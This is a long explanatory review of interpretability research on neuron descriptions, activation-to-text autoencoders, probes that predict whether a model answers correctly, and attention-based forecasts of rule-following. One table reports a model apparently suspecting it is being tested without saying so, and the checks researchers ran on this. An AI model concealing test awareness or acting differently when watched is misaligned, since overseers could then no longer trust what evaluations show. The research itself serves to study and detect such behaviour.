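Labels have since become cheaper and better. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used an 8-billion-parameter model to label every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. The labels scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics.

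### What a neuron adds to the output

An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the running list that later layers work on. A label for when the neuron is active may not describe what the neuron adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a Llama 3.1 8B neuron that pushes the model towards the token "John", both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's label, of the kind that Choi and colleagues produced, does not mention John.

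Someone who knew only when this neuron was active might conclude that it responds to two unrelated subjects, and would have no reason to expect ablating it to make "John" less likely. Its contribution to the output is much simpler. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

They also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. A researcher who correctly describes what the "John" neuron adds could therefore still wrongly predict that removing it would change the answer.

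### Are most neurons understandable?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are far easier to understand than he and most of the field had thought. He had started the OpenAI labelling project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

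By itself, this claim predicts little, because "one job" can be interpreted broadly. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". He regards these as offshoots of one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also seemed to have unrelated jobs, but many of them turned out to involve text where the next word was "boat". These explanations may well be right, but someone came up with them after seeing the activations. Cammarata also acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing. The claim becomes testable when researchers write down the job first and use it to forecast the neuron's activity on new text.

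His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) did this in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage when the comparison was random text. That is a large improvement on results from 2023, but random text is an easy comparison. Most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so this test would be unlikely to reveal that a "Colorado" neuron was also active on passages about Utah.

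In a harder test, a model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This tests whether the descriptions predict activations on new text, but only very high ones.

In a further test, closer to the model's output, the team ablated a neuron and then put back activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Unlike a correlation, this measure penalises simulation errors only as far as they affect the rest of the computation. But the model carries out the rest itself, so a person with only the description would still have to work out how the neuron's activity changes the output.

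Tigges and colleagues defend their focus on strong activations by showing that weak ones matter much less. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Forecasting should be easier in a basis where few units matter at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found that neurons are as sparse in this sense as the features of sparse autoencoders.

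The number of neurons needed for each token is still large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Forecasting one token of the largest model's output from neuron labels alone might therefore require combining hundreds of thousands of simulated activations, each with some error. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim.

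Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), recommends tests on unfamiliar text, including gibberish, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes a simple baseline test of whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. None of the three Goodfire tests makes this comparison, since they all concern the activity or effect of single neurons.

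### Neurons as detectors of harmful text

If neuron descriptions are accurate, researchers should be able to pick a useful neuron without training anything. Shone and Dunlap tried this in open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions, and their contributions to the output. The researchers then used the chosen neurons to detect harmful text.

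They generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison with search is the fairer test of the descriptions, because neither method learns from labelled examples of harmful text. It suggests that the neurons respond to more than tell-tale words, and that the descriptions are good enough to find those neurons. The trained classifiers had extra information, so their better results don't count against the descriptions, but they matter to anyone who can get labelled examples and needs the best detector.

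This supports a modest version of the October claim, that people can often tell what a neuron will respond to from its description. It does not test the 90% figure, because the agent could choose the best neurons. The forecast is also about the text rather than the model's behavior. A neuron can respond to instructions for making a weapon whether the model then refuses or complies.

Shone and Dunlap found that adding the chosen neurons' contributions while a model ran steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Because this result comes from intervening on the model, it isn't evidence about the unaltered model.

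### Turning a whole activation into words

Natural language autoencoders describe all the activations at one token and layer together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues insert these activations, a list of numbers $h$, into a copy of the target model where the numbers for a word would normally go. This copy, the verbalizer, generates four or five short snippets of text. A second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It converts the snippets back into a list of numbers, $\hat{h}$.

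Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild $h$ accurately. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always returned the average.

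Such a score means that the description contains enough information for the reconstructor to recover much of the activation. A good summary of the text would also help the reconstructor, so the score doesn't establish that the description is about the model's thinking. Before the main training, the verbalizer learned to imitate summaries of the text by Claude Opus 4.5, and this alone typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a more informative baseline from Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text, instead of a description, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder that read the activations at 12 positions.

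A high score also doesn't mean that every statement in a description is true. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description only has to identify an activation for reconstruction to work, and a false description can do that. In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. The wrong name still pointed the reconstructor to roughly the right subject.

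Deleting true statements from descriptions made reconstruction worse than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true. Statements were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. These results all concern statements about the text, which anyone can check. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also distinguishes whether a statement is true of the activation from whether it describes what the model goes on to compute, and a high reconstruction score guarantees neither.

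The Anthropic team ruled out the possibility that the descriptions were misleading because their wording contained a hidden code. If it did, paraphrasing a description, translating it into French or shuffling its snippets should have ruined the reconstruction, but these changes made it only slightly worse. The team also checked its main case studies on Claude Opus 4.6 by other means.

| What the descriptions suggested | Check | Result |
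|---|---|---|
| The model plans to end a couplet with "rabbit" | Change the description to "mouse", rebuild both versions and add the difference to the activations | The rhyme changed as intended about half the time |
| An early version answers in Russian because it takes the user for a Russian speaker | Look for a cause in the training data | The data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies |
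| The model reports its own answer, 491, and ignores a rigged tool's 492 | Trace which internal features affect the answer | The model had worked out its answer before calling the tool and attended to it more strongly |
| The model suspects a test without mentioning it | Compare tests with real use, steer the suspicion up or down, and make prompts more realistic | Signs of suspicion mostly changed as expected |

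The Russian case is especially convincing because the description led to a forecast about something outside the model, which researchers then found. The last case is more open to dispute because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. These checks therefore don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

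### From descriptions to behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative as training improved reconstruction, while the rate of false statements stayed about the same. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) also found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, but unsupported details increased too.

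Longer training can make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B over 500 steps and tested the descriptions for various kinds of information. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved a maths problem and when a book was written, although reconstruction kept improving.

Penalising false statements throughout training made descriptions vaguer. For a text about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary description named two other universities, while the penalised autoencoder's description mentioned a "likely university setting". The vaguer description is less likely to be wrong, but it also rules out much less. Applying the penalty only in a short final phase of training made statements more accurate with much less of this vagueness.

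The same study also tests a question about behaviour that can't be answered from the text alone. Qwen3-8B answered an exam question after seeing 30 others in which a black square marked the correct option. In the last question, the square marked a wrong option. When the model answered incorrectly, the team removed the mark and asked again to see whether it had caused the error. A judge had to predict whether the mark was the cause from a description of the activation at the last square. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and none of the team's changes to the method clearly raised it.

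In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, these descriptions added little to forecasts about prompt edits. The tests measured AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen edit that has an effect above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Clues in the descriptions scored 0.60, while a predictor that had read only the conversation scored 0.77. Adding the clues to that predictor raised its score by 0.001. When reading the descriptions changed the predictor's answer, it usually switched to "no effect", both when the edit had an effect (82% of changed answers) and when it did not (84%).

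Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do under other conditions. If so, even a perfectly accurate description of the activations could not provide that information.

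## Predicting correct and incorrect answers from activations

Models often write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so researchers have tried to predict correctness from the activations before the model writes anything. They train a probe on the activations at the last token of thousands of questions, each labelled by whether the model went on to answer it correctly. The probe then produces a score for a new question as soon as the model has read it.

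The usual measure is again AUROC, which here is how often the probe scores a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. Information about the model's overall success rate does not raise a probe's AUROC, but information about which questions are hard does. For example, almost any model can name the capital of France, while few can name the winner of a minor sports event in 1948. A probe can therefore score well by recognising only which questions are easy, without any information specific to the model.

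### Early evidence from 2022

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the share of correct answers. They retrained the rest of the model at the same time, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged.

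The largest model, with 52 billion weights, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without training on these other tasks, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

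Kadavath and colleagues recognised that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general. They compared two models of the same size trained on different data, using the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average estimate was 46.3% for the questions only it got right and 40.8% for those only model B got right. Model B's average was 47.7% for the questions only it got right and 40.9% for model A's. Each model's average was therefore higher for the questions it answered correctly, though only by 5 to 7 points. If the estimates had measured only general difficulty, both models would have given higher estimates to the same set of questions.

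They also trained each model on the other's record. Model A's record was equally predictable starting from either model (0.863), while model B's was slightly more predictable starting from B (0.872) than from A (0.846).

### Probes that read only the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a simpler method that leaves the model alone. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and for those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The difference $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the score of a new question with activations $h$ is its position along that direction:

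$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. The team used TriviaQA to find the direction for each of six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion weights, then tested it on other questions. They compared it with the confidence each model stated when asked, and with a classifier given only an embedding of the question, which is a list of numbers from a separate OpenAI model that summarises the text.

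| Test questions | Direction in activations | Classifier on question embeddings | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
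| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On new trivia questions, the embedding classifier did better than the activation probe for five of the six models, so reading the activations did not improve prediction. The probe did better mainly on unfamiliar factual questions, and it was of almost no use on GSM8K. On simple arithmetic, asking the largest model for its confidence worked better than the probe (0.913 against 0.835).

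Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the model's own competence that the question text lacks. But the classifier may just have learned which trivia topics were hard, and that knowledge wouldn't help with cities or birth years. The direction may also partly represent how famous something is. The birth years it rated Mistral 7B most likely to get right included those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which most models would answer correctly.

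### What the question gives away

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) lists several properties of a question that can predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Llama 3 8B's success rate on one dataset was close to 0% in some subject areas and close to 100% in others, so a probe could do well by recognising the subject. A question with two possible answers is easier to get right by luck than an open-ended one. Datasets also contain faulty answer keys. If the key accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

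To estimate how much of the predictive accuracy comes from self-knowledge, researchers measure the gain over a baseline that uses only the question's properties. The size of the gain depends heavily on how good that baseline is.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared each probe with a demanding baseline, the best of four classifiers that used the question's wording, length, subject and, in one case, a person's label for how hard it should be. For Qwen3-1.7B, the activations improved forecasts of correctness by 3 points or less on Kazei's new set of 784 questions, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was 21 to 25 points on two existing trivia datasets. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers had trained the models to refuse questions they tended to answer confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal.

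Even a large gain over a question-text baseline doesn't show that Llama's activations contain information specific to Llama. They may just represent a question's difficulty better than a count of its words does. A fairer comparison is with another language model given the same question.

### Another model's activations

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Masked by Consensus*, an ACL paper, using Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. To predict whether Qwen would answer a question correctly, they trained one probe on Qwen's activations and others on Llama's and Gemma's activations for the same questions. They trained every probe on the same labels, which recorded whether Qwen had been right. If Qwen's activations contain private information about its own success, the probe trained on them should do better than the others.

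Three of the datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) test factual knowledge, and two (MATH and GSM1K) test mathematical reasoning. On the full test sets, Qwen's and Llama's own activations gave no advantage. Gemma's gave a small advantage on factual questions, about 0.02 in AUROC. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting whether the other two models would answer correctly, which suggests that they represent questions better in general. None of the three models had an advantage in mathematics.

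Other researchers had found similar results. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a predictor trained on the answer records of several models matched or beat predictors trained only on the target model's record, and it also worked for models it had not been trained on.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was masking an advantage of probing a model's own activations. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe on Llama's activations can therefore predict well whether Qwen will answer correctly by detecting signs that Llama itself will.

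Suppose models A and B agree in this sense on 90% of 1,000 questions. Someone who knew only which questions B would get right could predict with 90% accuracy whether A would be right. Suppose also that two imperfect probes predict whether A will be right, one using A's activations and the other using B's. They are equally accurate on questions where the models agree, but the probe using A's activations is 10 percentage points more accurate where they disagree.

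| Questions | Number | Correct forecasts from B's activations | Correct forecasts from A's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right or both wrong | 900 | 675 | 675 |
| Only one model right | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| All | 1,000 | 720 (72%) | 730 (73%) |

The overall difference is only one point, so the team tested the probes separately on the questions where the target and outsider disagreed. They didn't retrain the probes on those questions, because a probe could then have learned that the target is right whenever the outsider is wrong.

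On these questions, a model's own activations gave a statistically significant advantage for all three models on all three factual datasets. The team then repeated the test with Qwen 3 32B, a larger model, as a fourth target and an additional outsider. This table lists the AUROC from the target's own activations minus the best AUROC from another model's, averaged over layers.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
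|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

With the stronger outsider, the advantage remained significant on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but on Mintaka it was significant only for Llama. There was no advantage on MATH. On GSM1K, the outside probes often did better, though each pair of the smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions there.

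The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew between about 25% and 40% of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues think this is where each model retrieves what it has memorised, which differs between models. The difficulty of a maths problem may depend more on its structure, which every model can detect.

These advantages are small. The paper gives the factual advantage as about 5%, but this is 5% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score. The same figures imply that Llama's own activations gave an AUROC of only about 0.5 on the TriviaQA disagreements, close to guessing. Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.081 at the best layers, but its own score there was only about 0.56.

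Testing on questions where A and B disagree also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. During training, it learns to predict that A will succeed when B's activations suggest that B will, because the two models usually agree. On the test questions, A fails whenever B succeeds, so any information in B's activations about B's own success pushes the forecast for A the wrong way. The measured gap includes both the help from A's activations and this harm from B's. Both effects require activations to contain model-specific information, so the gap is still evidence that such information exists, but it overstates how much A's activations would add in practice.

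The team considered a related objection, that questions near the limit of a model's knowledge are just harder to forecast. They reply that this should hurt both probes equally, whereas the outside probes declined more. But the outside probes would also decline more if B's own signals were misleading them.

### Difficulty or self-knowledge?

Some evidence from mathematics suggests that activations represent more than general difficulty. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 problems from American school maths competitions, each with a difficulty rating based on students' results. Probes predicted these human ratings from the activations with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They predicted the model's own success rate less well, at 0.64 for two Qwen maths models. But for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the probe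 predicted success better than the human ratings did.

This is compatible with the result on MATH because the two studies made different comparisons. The problems that are hard for one language model may also be hard for others, but differ from those that are hard for students. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not probe a second model's activations, so they can't say how much of the signal is specific to one model.

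Their probes also became less accurate when the target model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort. This may be because more of the outcome then depends on what the model writes after the probe reads its activations, which is one reason other researchers use probes during the written reasoning.

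Comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same question can hold difficulty constant. A question-only probe can't tell the two attempts apart, because their activations are identical before the first written token. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used activations from the first 48 tokens that a model wrote. A probe could often pick the right attempt from such a pair, but a simple classifier that read the same 48 tokens as text did just as well. Across different questions, activations added about 0.05 to the AUROC of a baseline that included features of the question.

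Even a signal that is specific to the model may track its confidence rather than its accuracy. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that questions that models answered with "I don't know" fell at the low end of the correctness direction, below the ones they attempted and got wrong. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated confidence from accuracy using cases where a model misjudged its own answer. For example, a model gives 14 × 14 as 197 and then says it believes the answer is correct. Lu read the activations at the end of the answer, before asking for that judgement. Lu fitted directions only to correct and incorrect answers, then tested them in another subject area on cases where correctness and self-judgement conflicted. In all eight comparisons, the directions ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected.

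These probes therefore mostly measure how difficult a question is for models in general, which another model's activations predict about as well. For factual questions, the activations probably also contain a small signal specific to the model, since both the 2022 comparison and the one by Ashuach and colleagues found it where two models disagreed. In mathematics, nobody has yet shown that a model's own activations predict its correctness better than a comparable model's do. A probe can still be useful even if it only measures difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues used theirs to send easy problems to cheaper models, and on MATH they matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

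### Checking for a known mechanism

A correctness probe may rely on patterns that don't affect the model's answer and that disappear when the inputs change. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether forecasts stay more accurate under such changes if researchers first work out how the model solves a task.

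In one task, the model reads "Then, Anna and Ben were working at the office. Ben decided to give a pen to" and has to output the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that models compute whether that name came first or second, then retrieve the name in that position. The position is a causal variable, an intermediate result that the answer depends on.

To find where the model stores it, the team used a form of activation patching that replaces only part of an activation. Let $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{source}}$ be the activations at the same place in two runs, and let the rows of $Q$ be a set of perpendicular directions. The patched activation takes its values along those directions from the second run and everything else from the first:

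$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{source}}$$

A training procedure adjusts $Q$ until these swaps change the answer as the two-step account predicts.

The team's first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the variable is in place on a new input. Suppose the new prompt uses Chinese names and the name that appears once comes first. The researchers take a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as one where Tom and Mary are working and Tom gives something away. The normal answer is "Mary", the second name. They insert the position variable from the Chinese prompt. If it really contains "first", the model should now answer "Tom". They repeat this with $k$ familiar prompts, and the score is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer:

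$$f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}_i = \text{expected}_i\right]$$

A high score leads to the forecast that the model's answer to the Chinese prompt is right.

The second method, value probing, reads the variable directly, with a classifier trained to tell "first" from "second" using only the directions that store the position. The score is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely value. A score of 0.98 predicts that the model will be right, while a score of 0.55 means that the variable has no clear value and the model will probably be wrong.

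The team tested both methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct with five tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Causal variable |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Output the name that appears once | Its position |
| Price tag | Say whether a price lies between two limits | Whether it is above the lower limit and below the upper one |
| Cities | Name the country of a city | The country |
| MMLU | Answer a multiple-choice exam question | Position of the chosen option |
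| Harry Potter | Follow an instruction not to identify the books | Whether to refuse |

They compared these methods with the probability the model gave its own output and with ordinary correctness probes. One probe read the last token of the prompt, another the causal variable, and a third activations outside the causal variable. Half of the test items were ones the model got right.

On familiar inputs, knowing the mechanism made little difference overall. The ordinary probe on the last token scored between 0.80 and 0.96. Counterfactual simulation did much better than this probe on names (0.999 against 0.822) and slightly better on cities, but slightly worse on the other three tasks. Value probing scored only between 0.60 and 0.89.

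The team then changed the inputs in ten ways that kept the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy. These are the AUROCs for seven of them.

| Change | Best output probability | Probe on last token | Probe on causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
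| City prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Example cities all from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Distracting exam option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Longer Harry Potter passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Reworded Harry Potter prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten changes. Value probing was much less consistent and did worse than an ordinary probe on both city tasks.

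### Does the mechanism improve transfer?

The cleanest comparison in the table is between the two ordinary probes, which differ only in where they read the activations. With Chinese names, reading the causal variable instead of the last token raised the score from 0.607 to 0.806. It also raised the scores on cities and prices. It made no difference on the exam and Harry Potter tasks, because the causal variable there is stored at the last token. So knowing where the model computes its answer improves transfer by up to about 0.2 in these tests.

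The further gain from counterfactual simulation is harder to interpret. The method needs the model's output and many additional runs, while an ordinary probe can work from a single run on the prompt. On the names task, Huang and colleagues also allow the expected position to come from either the model's output or the test prompt. Taking it from the prompt gives the method the right answer, which could help explain scores as high as 0.999.

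A causal role is neither sufficient nor always necessary for a variable to be a good predictor. Some early-layer activations strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it makes a mistake later. Some attention patterns predicted behaviour on unfamiliar inputs without causing it.

The larger limitation is that researchers need to know the mechanism first. They understood it well for names and prices, but a short program could check those answers directly. For the exam questions, they knew only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the law or algebra. On those questions, counterfactual simulation did only slightly better than the model's own output probability when the distracting option was present (0.810 against 0.770), and slightly worse on familiar questions. The method also relies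 on correct answers coming from the known mechanism. If the model switched to another equally good way to solve the task, the check would fail and the method would predict a wrong answer even though the answer was right.

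## Attention patterns that forecast behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Huang and colleagues' most robust forecasts used variables that help cause a model's answer. But a pattern can also forecast something without causing it, as a falling barometer forecasts a storm. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025, since revised), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked for such patterns in small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used a model's attention on familiar inputs to forecast which of two rules it would follow on a new kind of input. They also found that some attention patterns associated with a rule make a model follow it less.

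### Two rules that agree in training

The models read strings of opening and closing parentheses and accept or reject each one. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule accepts a string if the totals match:

$$o(n) = c(n)$$

The nesting rule also requires that every closing parenthesis has an earlier opening one to close:

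$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

The string `())(()` satisfies the counting rule, because it has three parentheses of each kind, but breaks the nesting rule. Its first three symbols are one opening parenthesis and two closing ones, so the third symbol has nothing to close. Li and colleagues call a position a violation if the closing parentheses up to that point outnumber the opening ones.

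The training data contained no strings of this kind.

| Example | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where the team used such strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Accept | Accept | Training and familiar tests |
| `()))` | Reject | Reject | Training and familiar tests |
| `())(()` | Accept | Reject | Unfamiliar test only |

A model that has learned either rule gets every training string right. Held-out strings of the same kinds can't show which rule it has learned, because both rules give the same answers on them. Its answer on `())(()`, where the rules disagree, depends on its architecture, its training settings and chance.

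The team trained 270 classifiers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three levels of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. They trained 15 models for each combination, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. The models were small, with at most about 153,000 weights. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds they were trained on.

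Li and colleagues then ran the models on 1,000 strings with equal counts but broken nesting, which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. The models' answers formed three clusters. One followed the counting rule and included 66 models that accepted every string; 61 of those models had a single layer. Another, made up of models with two or three layers, leaned towards the nesting rule.

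The third cluster contained 18 one-layer models from the runs without weight decay. On unfamiliar strings, they accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it would have given the wrong answer for about half of those that both rules reject. Many one-layer models seem to use the shortcut for a time during training. Li and colleagues suspect that the mechanism behind it survives in these 18 models, and that other parts of the network override it only on familiar strings. Tests of accuracy on familiar strings would not reveal the mechanism.

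Models vary in how consistently they follow the nesting rule, although the paper takes the clusters as evidence that models either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. Only 28 models rejected at least 90% of the unfamiliar strings, only three rejected all of them, and the results for three-layer models varied enormously. A forecast that a model will follow the rule is therefore often a forecast that it will tend to follow it.

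### Reading the attention

Each layer of a Transformer has several attention heads. At each position, a head divides a total weight of one among that position and the earlier ones, and takes in information from them in those proportions. These classifiers output their answer at a marker after the last parenthesis, so the team recorded how much weight each head put on each symbol at that marker's position.

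A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its attention weights on the violations from its weights on all the other symbols. On `())(()`, where the third symbol is the only violation, a head that gave that symbol a weight of 0.5 and no other symbol more than 0.1 would qualify. So would a head that gave the third symbol 0.01 and each of the others at least 0.1. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other symbols. In the familiar data, these strings all have unequal counts, since a properly nested string has no violations.

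Nearly all the hierarchical heads were one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always put more weight on the violations. Sign-matching heads put more weight on the violations if the last symbol is a violation, and on the other symbols if it isn't. Of the models with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type, and 8% both.

A model that only counts parentheses needs the two totals, not the places where nesting breaks. If its attention depends on those places, the model probably represents nesting, so it is more likely to apply the nesting rule to a string like `())(()`.

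### How good the forecasts are

One-layer models never learned the nesting rule and had no hierarchical heads. The other 180 models had two or three layers, and each counted as following the rule if it rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Of those with a hierarchical head, 96% followed the rule. But only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head. A Transformer can check nesting while spreading its attention evenly, so it can follow the rule without a hierarchical head.

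The 96% also needs a baseline, because many of these models would have followed the nesting rule anyway, as all the two-layer models with the strongest weight decay did. A further test predicted which held-out models belonged to the nesting cluster and compared the heads with two other predictors. One was a classifier trained on five general statistics of attention, such as the largest weight and the share of weight on the last tenth of the positions. The other used only a model's depth, number of heads and weight decay. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for ranking models in the nesting cluster above the others.

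| Predictor | Random split of the models | All models with one depth and weight decay held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With a random split, the attention patterns gave worse forecasts than the training settings. The second column is weak evidence that the settings fail on new kinds of model, because the design of the test nearly guarantees that result. The 30 models in each held-out group have the same depth and weight decay. The only setting that differs is the number of heads, which had no significant effect on the rule a model learned. The figure of 0.73 shows that among models with the same depth and weight decay, the attention patterns contain information about the rule that the settings do not.

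The five statistics don't involve nesting, yet they predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads. So the forecasts are good evidence that attention on familiar strings helps predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones, but weaker evidence that "this head tracks violations" correctly describes that attention. With the hierarchical heads, though, a person can see why the forecast should work and can make it without training a classifier on other models' results.

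### A second test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. Each model had about 19 million weights, and the models differed essentially only in their random seeds. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the correct question begins with "Does". A model could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These were the same word in every training sentence.

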